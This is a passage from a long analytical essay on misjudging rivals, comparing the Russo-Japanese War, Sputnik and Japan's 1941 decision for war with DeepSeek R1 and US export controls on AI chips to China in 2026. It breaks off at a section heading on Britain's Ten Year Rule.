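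They also missed much of what had changed inside Japan. The Meiji reforms ran from 1869 to 1890. Japanese delegations went to Europe and the United States to find out what made those countries powerful. They concluded that Japan could import modern weapons without Western institutions but would need those institutions to produce its own. Only two of the reforms on Paine's list, conscription and a general staff, were military. The others included compulsory elementary schooling, a central bank, a cabinet, a professional civil service, Western-style courts and a parliament.

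A count of battleships leaves out several factors that affected the war. Japanese soldiers could read a manual, whereas many Russian soldiers were illiterate. Japan paid for two-fifths of its war with loans, at interest rates that fell as it won battles, while Russia eventually could not find lenders. Japan's leaders decided on war in cabinet, but the tsar saw his ministers one at a time, and in Manchuria it was unclear whether Kuropatkin or a royal favourite, Admiral Alekseyev, was in command. Both countries had bought warships abroad, but the Japanese navy trained constantly and the Russian navy spent very little time at sea.

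Paine is less convincing on how the reforms helped Japan put men in the field. When her interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked about this, she said "I don't know the answer" and turned to Japanese habits of hard work and service to the emperor. Patel's own suggestion, defence spending, is easier to check. He says Japan spent about 5 percent of its output on defence in the decade before the war and 10 percent in 1904, well above the Russian share. A smaller country that spends a larger share of its income can match a bigger one for a while, and a foreign government can estimate that share without having to judge national character.

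Some of the evidence was in public treaties. In July 1894 Britain agreed to deal with Japan as a legal equal. In 1902 it became Japan's ally and promised to join the fighting if a second European power sided with Russia in an Asian war. The Russians could see from these treaties that the leading naval power had changed its opinion of Japan.

The Russians also overrated how much of their own strength they could use. Russia had more than 130 million people, but most of them, and most of its railways, were in Europe. The line to Manchuria had a single track and a gap at Lake Baikal, and when the war began it could deliver only 20,000 to 40,000 men a month. Russia could make little use of its population in Manchuria until the railway could carry more men.

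### The bargain Russia turned down

Russia sent 100,000 troops into Manchuria during the Boxer Rebellion, a Chinese uprising against foreigners in 1900, and kept them there after the other powers withdrew theirs. Japan offered to recognise Russian dominance in Manchuria if Russia recognised Japanese dominance in Korea. The Russians stalled, and Japan attacked Port Arthur. Nineteen months later the two countries signed a peace treaty at Portsmouth, New Hampshire.

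| | Japan's offer before the war | The settlement of 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Japanese dominance | Japanese dominance |
| Manchuria | Russian dominance | Russian troops leave, and Japan gains the south |
| Port Arthur, Dalny and their railway | Remain Russian | Pass to Japan |
| Sakhalin, a Russian island north of Japan | Not part of the exchange | Southern half passes to Japan |
| Payment by Russia | None | None |

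Both versions disposed of land that belonged to neither Russia nor Japan. Manchuria was Chinese, and in *China and the Russo Japanese War* Nish calls China, in a sense, the war's main victim.

Russia did worse under the treaty on every point except Korea and the payment, where the two versions were the same. Losing a war would be expected to bring worse terms, so the comparison alone does not prove that stalling was foolish. Waiting favoured Russia. Its railway was improving, and Paine says that its navy in Asia, then about three-quarters the size of Japan's, was due to overtake Japan's in about 1905. A government that expects to be stronger next year does well to put off a settlement if its rival also waits, and the Russians assumed that they would decide when a war began.

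So they may have judged the long-term balance correctly and still misjudged what Japan would dare to do first. They also paid too little attention to how much each side cared. Japan's leaders saw foreign powers carving up China and feared the same fate for Japan. Russia's interests near Korea included timber concessions for royal favourites, and Russian soldiers had trouble seeing why they should die in Manchuria. The side with more at stake will usually accept heavier losses, which makes it stronger than one would expect from its numbers.

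### The Baltic Fleet

In April 1904 Admiral Makarov, the new commander of the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, died when his flagship hit a mine. Nicholas then decided to send much of his Baltic Fleet on an 18,000-mile voyage to relieve the base. Admiral Rozhestvensky, whom he chose to lead it, predicted disaster. Paine (2024), reviewing the historian Rotem Kowner's book on the campaign, notes that the admiral understood, as the tsar did not, that no navy fights a major naval power so far from home without bases where it can refit and resupply. As in 1941, someone just below the ruler was right but could not change the decision.

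Soon after leaving the Baltic, the fleet opened fire at night on British fishing boats in the North Sea, 60 miles off the English coast. Russian agents had sent exaggerated reports of Japanese torpedo boats lying in wait, and Rozhestvensky apparently believed that some were hiding among the trawlers. In less than a year, the Russians had gone from dismissing the Japanese navy to exaggerating its reach, without ever making a sound assessment of it.

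Because of the mistake, Britain put its fleet on a war footing and pressed France and Portugal to keep the Russians out of their colonial ports. A U.S. Naval Institute account describes the rest of the voyage. Crews with little ocean experience loaded coal by the sack from supply ships in open water, and the ships sometimes collided. Men fell ill with malaria and dysentery, and the meat rotted in the heat. Off Indochina the sailors heard that a ship was bringing mail from home, but the letters were ones they had posted themselves from Madagascar. Rozhestvensky, who had never commanded even a small group of warships, held no full conference with his captains before the battle.

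Port Arthur surrendered on 2 January 1905, which removed the reason for the voyage. Paine thinks the fleet should have turned back. It continued towards Vladivostok, Russia's other Pacific base, and on 27 May the refitted Japanese fleet met it in the strait near the island of Tsushima. Three of the 38 Russian warships reached Vladivostok. Nearly 5,000 Russians and 110 Japanese died. Kowner (2022), in *Time to Remember, Time to Forget*, puts Russia's losses at 198,721 tons of shipping sunk, captured or interned, which was 92.5 percent of the fleet, and Japan's at 265 tons.

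Contemporaries found it hard to explain such a result by comparing the ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Why Togo Won* (1905), written that October from what it called meagre reports, judged the two fleets almost equal in material and bravery and credited the victory to better ship handling and gunnery. Later writers do find material differences, such as the Japanese ships' greater speed and faster rate of fire, and Kowner's book credits speed along with tactics and command. Either way, a list of the ships on each side would have suggested something like an even fight. Kowner adds that the scale of the victory was a shock, but that few people were surprised Japan won, because it had won almost every earlier naval engagement. By May 1905 the tsar had fifteen months of evidence about the Japanese navy, so he had less excuse for underrating it than in February 1904.

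Paine's lecture is reliable on Tsushima but less so on some other details. She says that 45,000 Japanese soldiers died in the siege of Port Arthur. Kowner puts Japan's losses in the whole war up to Tsushima at more than 80,000 men, so her figure would put more than half of them in one siege. Her figure probably includes the wounded. She also calls Itō Hirobumi prime minister, but Katsura Tarō held that office during the war. Neither mistake affects her argument about underrating a rival.

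### Did Japan win or did Russia give up?

Japanese skill cannot fully explain the outcome, because Russia made peace while its army was growing. By Paine's count, the Russian army was three times the size of Japan's after Mukden, the last major land battle. The railway could by then bring 100,000 men a month, many of them much better soldiers than those who had fought at the start of the war. Japan had run out of men, and Paine believes one more land battle would have shattered its army.

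Patel raised the obvious alternative explanation with her, that Russia stopped fighting because of long-standing troubles at home and Japan was lucky. In January 1905 troops in St Petersburg fired on demonstrators, and strikes and peasant revolts spread until the government seemed close to collapse.

Paine accepts that this is a good argument and may be right. Japan had tried to encourage revolution in Russia, and a Japanese colonel in Stockholm was paying Finnish and Polish revolutionaries. But Paine gives more weight to the tsar's incompetence. She says Peter the Great would have found some loyal units, crushed the riots and fought the next battle, and that after a victory the revolution would have faded. In her review of Kowner's book, she adds that Russia could no longer borrow abroad even before Tsushima, and concludes that Nicholas apparently "lost heart".

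Nobody can test what Peter the Great would have done, but the order of events is some evidence. In February 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt let both sides know that he was willing to mediate, and in March Japan announced that it was ready to talk. Kowner reports that the Russians flatly refused, although the revolution had already begun. They changed their minds only after Tsushima and the Japanese occupation of Sakhalin. Unrest alone, then, did not make the tsar negotiate. But it may well explain why he did not fight on after losing the fleet, since his army could still be supplied by rail.

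Paine's reply also weakens her own thesis. She opens the lecture by arguing that clever decisions in Tokyo overturned the balance of power in Asia, and Koda, in *The Russo-Japanese War*, likewise credits the strategy and coordination of Japan's leaders. But if a stronger tsar would have won from the same position, the result depended partly on who ruled Russia, which Japan's leaders did not control. Their good decisions explain how a smaller country had won a string of victories by the spring of 1905, but not why Russia then stopped fighting.

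Russia's rulers were right that their country was stronger overall, but wrong about how much of that strength they could bring to Manchuria in 1904 and how long they would be willing to keep using it there. Because Japan came close to defeat, the lesson about underrating a rival is not simply that small, well-organised countries beat large, badly run ones.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, a 22-inch metal sphere that did little more than beep. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that Americans already thought a satellite was possible but did not expect the seemingly backward Soviet Union to launch one first.

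President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers had been warned that a Soviet satellite was coming, as Ryan and Keeley (2017) show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. In December 1955 a national intelligence estimate said that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 another said they could do it that year. Soviet scientists talked openly about their plans, and a July report quoted one as saying that the launch would come in September or October. The CIA could not predict the exact day, and it had trouble telling preparations for a satellite launch from preparations for a missile test.

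Ryan and Keeley also quote a later internal review that found the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts, although they were writing in the CIA's own journal and might be expected to defend the agency's record. Herbert Scoville, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, later called Sputnik a case where "we guessed right, but still did not succeed."

The launch also did not prove that the United States had been unable to go first. In 1955 the army had proposed launching a satellite on its existing Redstone rocket, which could have been ready a year before the navy's Vanguard. Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard because it carried better instruments and the president wanted to keep the satellite visibly separate from military missiles. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries, which would later help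 American spy satellites. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first launch would bring great prestige, but Eisenhower did not think the prestige was worth a race. He had a fairly accurate idea of what the Soviets could do but misjudged how Americans would react.

Sputnik was real evidence about Soviet rockets, because a country that can put a satellite into orbit has gone a long way towards building a missile that can reach another continent. This was the part that concerned Eisenhower. The launch did not show how many such missiles the Soviets had or could build, and it was poor evidence about their economy or their technology in general. Eisenhower had learned from U-2 spy plane photographs that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. When he told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", he kept the photographs secret,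 and neither the press nor the public believed him. Many Americans now swung towards overrating the Soviet Union, much as the Russians had overrated Japan in the North Sea.

Sputnik is therefore an awkward example of strategic surprise as Langan Riekhof and Lin define it, because the most important decision maker had been expecting a launch. But the CIA had told only a few senior members of Congress, and the rest were as surprised as the public. The launch easily met the remaining criteria. It led to a large response, including the creation of a military research agency, ARPA, in 1958.

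The error also did much less harm than in Russia, largely because it was the public that underrated the Soviet Union in 1957, while the president had sound information. The Russians who underrated Japan in 1904 were the ones deciding whether to bargain or risk a war. The United States lost prestige and Eisenhower lost a political argument, but the country did not send a fleet to war because of a false estimate.

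### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison was apt in one respect, because Americans already had models of this kind and were surprised that a Chinese company had produced one that could compete with them. In Langan Riekhof and Lin's account, the release overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale.

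R1 upset a second assumption, that better AI requires ever more computing power. According to Liu and Widder, investment portfolios, electricity planning and export controls had all come to depend on this idea. R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. Investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. This was a sharper challenge than Sputnik had been, because Americans were counting computing power much as Russian planners had counted ships and men, and R1 called that measure into question.

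People soon drew conclusions from R1 that the evidence didn't support. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua wrote that R1 had put China in the lead, with the United States following. But R1 was competitive with the best models, not ahead of them, and a single product from one company is thin evidence of a country's strength. R1 also didn't show that China could do without American technology. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the export controls. Chinese engineers who celebrated the model online pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software.

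American and Chinese officials drew opposite conclusions about the controls from the same chip. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused Nvidia of designing the chip to get around the rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. An article on Xinhua's website said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. R1 is not enough to settle the question, because measuring the controls' effect would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to the best chips.

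The narrowest reading of DeepSeek, that Chinese companies can build competitive models, has held up best nearly two years later. It no longer depends on one firm, since Moonshot has overtaken DeepSeek. It is still unclear how much the Chinese laboratories owe to distillation. A laboratory that trains on the outputs of a stronger model can follow it closely but may be unable to pass it. If the crackdown on distillation works, the size of the gap with the leading models over the next year or so should show how much the Chinese laboratories relied on it.

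Estimates from late 2026 still put China behind, contrary to the claim that it had taken the lead. Nor has clever engineering made chips less important, as some people hoped and others feared it would. Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up on scale after R1, and that American officials used it to argue for building faster. Efficient methods help laboratories with few chips, but laboratories with many can copy those methods once they are published.

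The Russian case only partly fits the rivalry between the United States and China. Like Russia, the United States has more of the resource that everyone counts, which is now computing capacity. But Russia had to bring its soldiers to the war over an unfinished railway, while companies can use most American chips now. American officials could also revise their opinion of DeepSeek within weeks and suffer only embarrassment, whereas Nicholas had to lose a war before he revised his opinion of Japan. Japan was a small country making one great effort before Russia's reserves arrived. China has about four times as many people as the United States and generates far more electricity.

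The analogy with 1904 concerns how officials estimate a rival's strength. The Russians kept track of Japan's ships but apparently did not study how Japan had used them against China. An American official who tracks only the number of chips that reach China is in a similar position. R1 did not shock most AI researchers, so an official in Washington who had asked them could have had a better estimate before January 2025. A Chinese official who takes R1 as proof that export controls are harmless, and never asks what American laboratories can do with their much greater computing power, is also underrating a rival.

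## How a closing deadline leads to attack: Japan in 1904 and 1941

Russia's rulers underestimated Japan in 1904, but Japan's leaders assessed Russia fairly accurately. They expected Russia to become too strong for them within a few years, so they attacked while they still had a chance of winning. In 1941 their successors reasoned in much the same way about the United States and started a war that ruined Japan.

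### Why a weakening state may attack

Suppose two states quarrel over something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 20. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning today but only a 20 percent chance in three years. For that state, fighting now is worth 30 (half of 100, minus the cost of 20), and fighting in three years is worth nothing. Its rival would also get 30 from a war today, so both would do better to split the prize and get 50 each.

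The split may not last. In three years the rival can demand most of the prize, and the weaker state will have nothing to gain by fighting for it. If the weaker state expects this, it may turn down the 50 and fight now for the 30. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot easily commit to limiting its demands later. A window of opportunity is most dangerous when the state that has it sees no settlement it can both accept and rely on.

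*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) applies related reasoning to economic growth. A strong state that fears a weaker one's growth may try to hold it back, and the weaker state may then prefer war, even if it is rising. Monteiro and Debs find the risk greater when institutions do little to constrain the strong state. This fits the example, because a government that can change its policy overnight struggles to make believable promises.

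Paine calls an open window of opportunity a sign of weakness, because time is on the adversary's side. She adds that a state has to finish, not just start, what it plans before the window closes.

### The timetable of 1904

Japan's window for war with Russia opened around 1902. By then it had completed a military build-up, paid for with the indemnity from China after the war of 1894–95. Its alliance with Britain, which ran until 1907, also made France unlikely to fight beside Russia.

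Japan had limited time to attack because Russia's fleet was due to overtake its own in about 1905 and the Trans-Siberian Railway was improving. Japan began the war with four armies, or about 180,000 men by Paine's figure of 45,000 per army. At the railway's early rate of 20,000 to 40,000 men a month, Russia needed between four and a half and nine months to send that many soldiers. At the later rate of 100,000 a month, it needed less than two months.

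Japan's leaders also had reason to doubt Russian promises. In April 1902 Russia had agreed with China to withdraw its troops from Manchuria in three stages, but it stopped after the first. Japan still offered to trade Manchuria for Korea, and negotiated for about half a year. Its leaders chose war once they concluded that the Russians were dragging out the talks until the balance shifted.

Japan broke off relations with Russia on 6 February 1904. On the night of 8 February its destroyers fired torpedoes at the Russian ships anchored outside Port Arthur and damaged two battleships and a cruiser. Japan declared war two days later.

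The raid achieved rather little, since most of the fleet was still afloat and could threaten the ships that supplied Japan's soldiers on the mainland. One of the four armies therefore had to besiege the base. Japan had few guns that were heavy enough, so it took others off its warships. General Nogi, who commanded the siege, ordered four infantry assaults that caused heavy casualties. He grasped the importance of a hill 203 metres high only after the second assault. An observer on top could see the harbour and correct the aim of howitzers hidden behind the hills. The Japanese took the hill around the beginning of December and sank most of the remaining battleships within days, ten months after the surprise attack.

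Meanwhile, Japan's other armies barely had enough shells, officers and horses at the Battle of Liaoyang in early September, and their supply system almost collapsed at the Shaho in October. The Russian railway improved during the war, so Japan's opportunity was shrinking while it fought.

Japan got out of its 1904 war with Russia in time because its leaders had planned how to stop. When they decided on war, Itō Hirobumi, the leading civilian statesman, was already recruiting Viscount Kaneko, a Harvard graduate acquainted with President Theodore Roosevelt, to prepare the way for American mediation. Itō's son-in-law went to Britain to help maintain its alliance with Japan. Before leaving to command in Manchuria, Field Marshal Ōyama told the navy minister that he was relying on him to say when to stop fighting. After the victory at Mukden, Field Marshal Yamagata warned that Russia would never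 ask for peace unless Japan invaded Moscow or St Petersburg, which he knew it could not do.

### The two deadlines of 1941

In July 1941, with its army stuck in China, Japan occupied the south of French Indochina. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) regards this as the proximate cause of the Pacific War, because it put Japanese forces within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Oil shipments soon stopped, and Japan lost 80 percent of its supply.

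On 5 November Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the government's Planning Board, told a conference in front of the emperor how long the oil would last. Japan would have 8.4 million kilolitres in stock on 1 December and would use 5.2 million in the first year of a war. Dividing one by the other gives about nineteen months. The plan was to capture the wells in the Indies before then, and Suzuki forecast the following, in millions of kilolitres:

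| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supply, including captured wells | 0.85 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Consumption | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Left over, besides a reserve of 1.5 | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

If everything went as forecast, Japan would have eleven days' oil to spare at the end of the second year. Paine faults the army and navy for taking territory without asking how they would get its resources home. This is slightly unfair to Suzuki's board, which did estimate shipping losses, but American submarines later sank far more ships than the board had allowed for.

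Apart from oil, the navy faced a second deadline because the American fleet was about to grow. In 1941 the Japanese fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American fleet. Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the US Navy enormously, and Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 50 percent by 1943 and 30 percent by 1944. At the time, Japan had ten aircraft carriers, and the United States had three in the Pacific. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan had a chance of winning then but would lose it with time.

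The government reached its decision through a series of conferences that set deadlines. On 2 July it resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On 6 September it gave diplomacy until early October. That deadline passed without an agreement. Prime Minister Konoe, unable to persuade the army to leave China, resigned, and General Tōjō Hideki replaced him. The conference of 5 November extended the talks to the end of the month. The Americans insisted that Japan leave both Indochina and China, and on 1 December an imperial conference confirmed the attack. Tōjō said that Japan stood on the threshold of "glory or oblivion". Paine reports that Tōjō gave the Pearl Harbor plan a 50 percent chance, and that Admiral Yamamoto, who had devised it, was not sure the odds were even that good.

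### Forecasts of defeat that changed nothing

Yamamoto had been warning against the war for more than a year. About two months before Pearl Harbor, in a passage that Record quotes, he predicted that the Americans would not stop fighting while Japan was ahead, that the war would last years, and that Japan would run out of materials and struggle to replace its ships. He concluded, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

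Younger officials had come to the same conclusion more systematically. In the summer of 1941, the Total War Research Institute, founded by the government in 1940, had some thirty-five promising officers, civil servants and company employees act as a cabinet facing war with the United States. They found that Japan would do well at first, lose ships faster than it could build them, and be beaten in a long war that the Soviet Union would join near the end. In late August they presented their findings to the real cabinet. By participants' later accounts, Tōjō, then army minister, told them not to talk about the findings and said that it was only a desk exercise, that unforeseen events decide wars, and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

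The forecast changed nothing, partly because it told Japan's leaders little they didn't already know. They knew that American industry was about ten times the size of theirs, and few of them expected to win a long war. They hoped to wear the Americans down by making them fight for one island after another. According to Record, they thought the alternatives to war were economic suffocation or the surrender of their empire on the mainland. Leaders who believed this could accept every figure in the institute's forecast and still prefer to gamble on war.

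Japan's leaders made their worst mistake in judging what a settlement was worth. In the example with the invented numbers, war is attractive only if the best available deal is worth less than 30, and they treated a deal that required withdrawing from China as worth close to nothing. They had calculated their oil supply to within a few days' use, but nobody made a comparable estimate of how Japan would live without its empire. Japan lost the empire and became rich after the war. Its leaders could not have known that in 1941, but they could have considered whether the country could prosper without an empire.

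No single official could easily stop the process, either. The army would not give up what it had lost so many men for. The navy had justified its budget for years by saying it was preparing to fight the United States, and in October its minister, who doubted that it could win, left the decision to the prime minister instead of saying so. The earlier victory made it even harder to object. Paine observes that people tend to remember a successful war as easier and less risky than it was. Tōjō's remark about 1904 is a good example, because Japan's leaders at that time had been frightened enough to arrange a mediator before they started the war.

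### What had changed since 1904

Neither the raid on Port Arthur nor the raid on Pearl Harbor disabled the enemy's navy. The American carriers were at sea on 7 December 1941, and the Japanese left the fuel tanks and repair yards alone. The failure mattered less in 1904 because the Russian fleet mostly stayed in harbour until the Japanese could bring up their guns. Paine thinks Japan's plan needed a "cooperative adversary", which she says Nicholas II was and the United States was not.

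Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, suggested that Japan expected the United States to crack after about a year of war, as Russia had. Record's account supports him. Many Japanese leaders thought Americans were soft, fond of comfort, and split by class, race and party. The expectation was not unreasonable, since Russia really was divided in 1905, but Japan's leaders had very little evidence that the United States would crack too. The attack itself did a great deal to unite Americans.

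Japan was also much more isolated in 1941 than in 1904. In the earlier war it had isolated Russia, and it had British backing, foreign loans and an American mediator. In 1941 Britain and the United States were its enemies. Paine points out that Japan's main war was with China, and that Japan responded to its frustration there by attacking every colonial power in the region at once, which also brought Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands into the war on China's side.

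Japan's aims had grown too. In 1904 it wanted Russian troops out of Manchuria and a free hand in Korea. Russia could concede both and remain a great power. By 1941 Japan wanted to replace the government of China and expel Western influence from South-East Asia. The plan for ending the war, which the government adopted on 15 November, relied on Germany defeating Britain and on the United States then losing the will to fight. The Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow began on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor.

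### Did the embargo cause the war?

The political scientist Dale Copeland's general theory puts fear of losing trade at the centre of such decisions. Liberal theorists hold that trade keeps the peace because war would destroy it, while realists hold that it leaves a state vulnerable and so more inclined to fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that the effect depends on what the state expects. A state has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue or grow, but war becomes more attractive if it expects to lose access to things it needs. This fear can also grow through what he calls a "trade-security spiral", in which one side reduces its dependence and the other takes this as a hostile sign and does the same.

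Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and counted 86.7 percent of the relevant cases as supporting it. Japan in 1941 fits it easily. Japan depended on American oil, the United States tightened its export licences from 1940, and Japan attacked a few months after the oil stopped.

The political scientist Benjamin Fordham thinks the count proves less than it seems to. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), he objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods that led up to them. That leaves out rivals that reconciled, as Britain and the United States did after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border. Without such cases, nobody can say how often a state expects to lose its trade and does not go to war, which an official considering an embargo would need to know.

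Fordham also rejects Copeland's claim that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions for war. Copeland found few documents in which leaders discussed domestic pressure. Fordham replies that in Japan this pressure had already determined which leaders made the decision. Assassinations and other means had helped remove people who might have compromised. In 1936, for instance, rebellious army officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold down military spending. The leaders who remained thought Japan's standing as a great power was worth a war that many of them expected to lose.

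Paine traces the war to China, where she says the fighting began in 1931 with Japan's seizure of Manchuria. She describes the oil embargo as a reaction to Japan's ill-considered move into Indochina. Record stands between her and those who blame Washington. He calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but he also holds that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan". In his view, the Americans misjudged it because they could not imagine a sensible Japanese leader choosing war.

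Historians disagree about whether the United States intended the embargo. Lehmann (2009) concludes that it was deliberate and followed from a policy dating from the years after the First World War. Others argue that officials enforced the freeze more strictly than Roosevelt meant them to. Leaders in Tokyo could see that the oil tankers had stopped coming, but not whether Washington had intended this.

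Japan had accepted the risk of war on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, so the embargo cannot have been what first turned its leaders towards the south. The naval balance would have worsened for Japan even if the oil had kept flowing. But the embargo brought forward to 1941 a problem that Japan would otherwise have faced in 1943 or 1944, and it took away the moderates' best argument, that Japan could safely wait. The embargo probably explains the date of the attack quite well, but it explains much less about why Japan's leaders found every peaceful alternative unacceptable. On that question, Fordham and Paine are more persuasive than Copeland.

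### American chip controls in late 2026

People who worry about export controls on chips often have this embargo in mind. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, under rules that have changed repeatedly and now depend on how powerful the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, has let officials consider licences case by case since 15 January for Nvidia's H200 and for comparable or weaker chips. Officials presume that they will refuse licences for anything stronger. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users or delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

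Chinese companies cannot get round this by buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that businesses with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other companies' data centres, but the Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that the new rule should prevent companies from evading the restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get licences. The rule took effect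 on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The Chinese government has put its own limits on the chips that Washington permits. It let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without approval for import (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Later that month Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to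 China*, 2026).

### How far chips resemble oil

The clearest difference between the two cases is that China has refused to take American chips available to it. If 600,000 barrels of American oil had been available to Japan in Hong Kong in October 1941, the Japanese government would have sent for them at once.

Chinese companies do depend on American chips. No Chinese chip yet matches some of the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, especially in training models, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. But a shortage of Nvidia chips slows Chinese AI laboratories and the companies that use their models without stopping the country's navy, factories or power stations, whereas Japan needed oil to move its fleet and much of its army.

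Chip stockpiles also differ from oil stockpiles because chips keep working for years instead of being used up like fuel. Nobody can therefore divide China's stock by its yearly use to find when it will run out. After a complete cut-off, Chinese laboratories would still have all the chips they had installed, and would fall behind gradually as American companies added newer ones. This gradual decline would give China a much weaker reason to act by a particular date.

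Japan had tried to replace imported oil with synthetic fuel but produced very little. China has better substitutes. James says domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market, and officials want companies to run finished models on them and save the scarce H200s for training. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These substitutes don't close the gap in computing capacity, but China can keep producing competitive models with what it has.

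China's leaders do not behave as though they had a deadline. By restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, they accept less computing power today so that their own chip industry will be stronger later. That makes sense only if they believe that time is on their side, or at least that they can wait, whereas Japan's leaders in the autumn of 1941 believed that time was against them and that they could not wait.

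This could change if Chinese leaders came to think that the next few years of AI would settle the balance of power for good. American officials sometimes encourage the idea. The November rule uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" and is meant to keep Chinese companies from using them to train advanced models. Officials in Beijing could infer that the United States expects a decisive advantage and intends to deny China one.

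The comparable target for China is Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200 and most of Nvidia's other advanced chips. In 1941 Japan could seize the oil it lacked. Its troops captured the wells in the Indies and had many of them working again fairly soon, though it could not protect the tankers. By contrast, China could conquer Taiwan and still get almost no advanced chips, because TSMC's plants depend on machines, spare parts, chemicals and designs from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, all of which would stop arriving on the first day of a war.

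It could, however, deprive the United States of them. American laboratories now rely on Taiwan's factories far more than Chinese laboratories do, partly because of the controls. According to the liberal argument about trade, China has a reason to keep the factories running if it can buy TSMC's chips. If it cannot, it loses less when the factories are destroyed, while the United States loses a great deal. It is uncertain how much this matters to Beijing, whose claim to the island rests on sovereignty and is far older than the chip industry.

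### Do the controls deter or provoke?

An embargo can deter only if the other side still has something to lose. By August 1941 the United States had imposed its heaviest economic penalty, so it had little left to threaten if Japan moved further south. The chip controls of 2026 leave more in reserve. China can still buy some American chips, and its total trade with the United States and American allies is far larger than the chip trade. It would risk all of that by attacking Taiwan. On this view, moderate controls limit what China's military can do with AI while keeping a larger punishment available. China has also not responded to four years of controls with military force.

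That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the United States also restricted Japan step by step, and Japan tolerated each step until the one that cut off its oil. When a government tightens restrictions slowly, each quiet year shows only that its rival can tolerate the current level, not whether it will tolerate the next.

The case that the controls provoke China starts from Copeland's theory, which centres on the supply a state expects. Chinese companies have little basis for predicting theirs. Washington barred the H200, allowed it after a summit between the two presidents, wrote detailed conditions for it, and then targeted data centres abroad. The January and November rules both took effect without the usual period for public comment, as export-control law permits. Monteiro and Debs would count this as a weak constraint on the stronger state. Even a generous American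 offer on chips might now fail to reassure China, because this administration or the next could withdraw it within days.

So far, China has responded to the export controls by building its own chips and keeping out American ones, as the trade-security spiral would predict. American companies lose sales, and Washington loses some of its influence, because a country that no longer buys American chips has no need to fear losing them. These are real disadvantages of the controls, but they are much less serious than a military attack like Pearl Harbor.

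Washington's terms also differ. In 1941 it demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina before trade could resume, which Japan's leaders found humiliating. The chip controls demand no such retreat, so a Chinese leader can accept them without public surrender. But Washington has also set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted, and the January rule justifies them as needed to maintain American technological superiority. China's lack of a deadline is the main thing keeping this from being dangerous. A full embargo that also covered the weaker chips, the machines to make them and ordinary electronics would come much closer to the situation of 1941, particularly if Chinese leaders were by then convinced that the lead in AI was about to become permanent.

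## How commitments outgrow forces: Britain against Germany and Japan

In December 1941 Japan also attacked British Malaya and Singapore. For twenty years Britain had promised to defend them by sending its main fleet from Europe, but when the attack came, most of that fleet was busy with Germany and Italy. While Japan overreached by taking on new aims, Britain had hardly any new aims in Asia and overreached by keeping its old promises as it cut its forces and its likely enemies increased from none to three.

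### The Ten Year Rule

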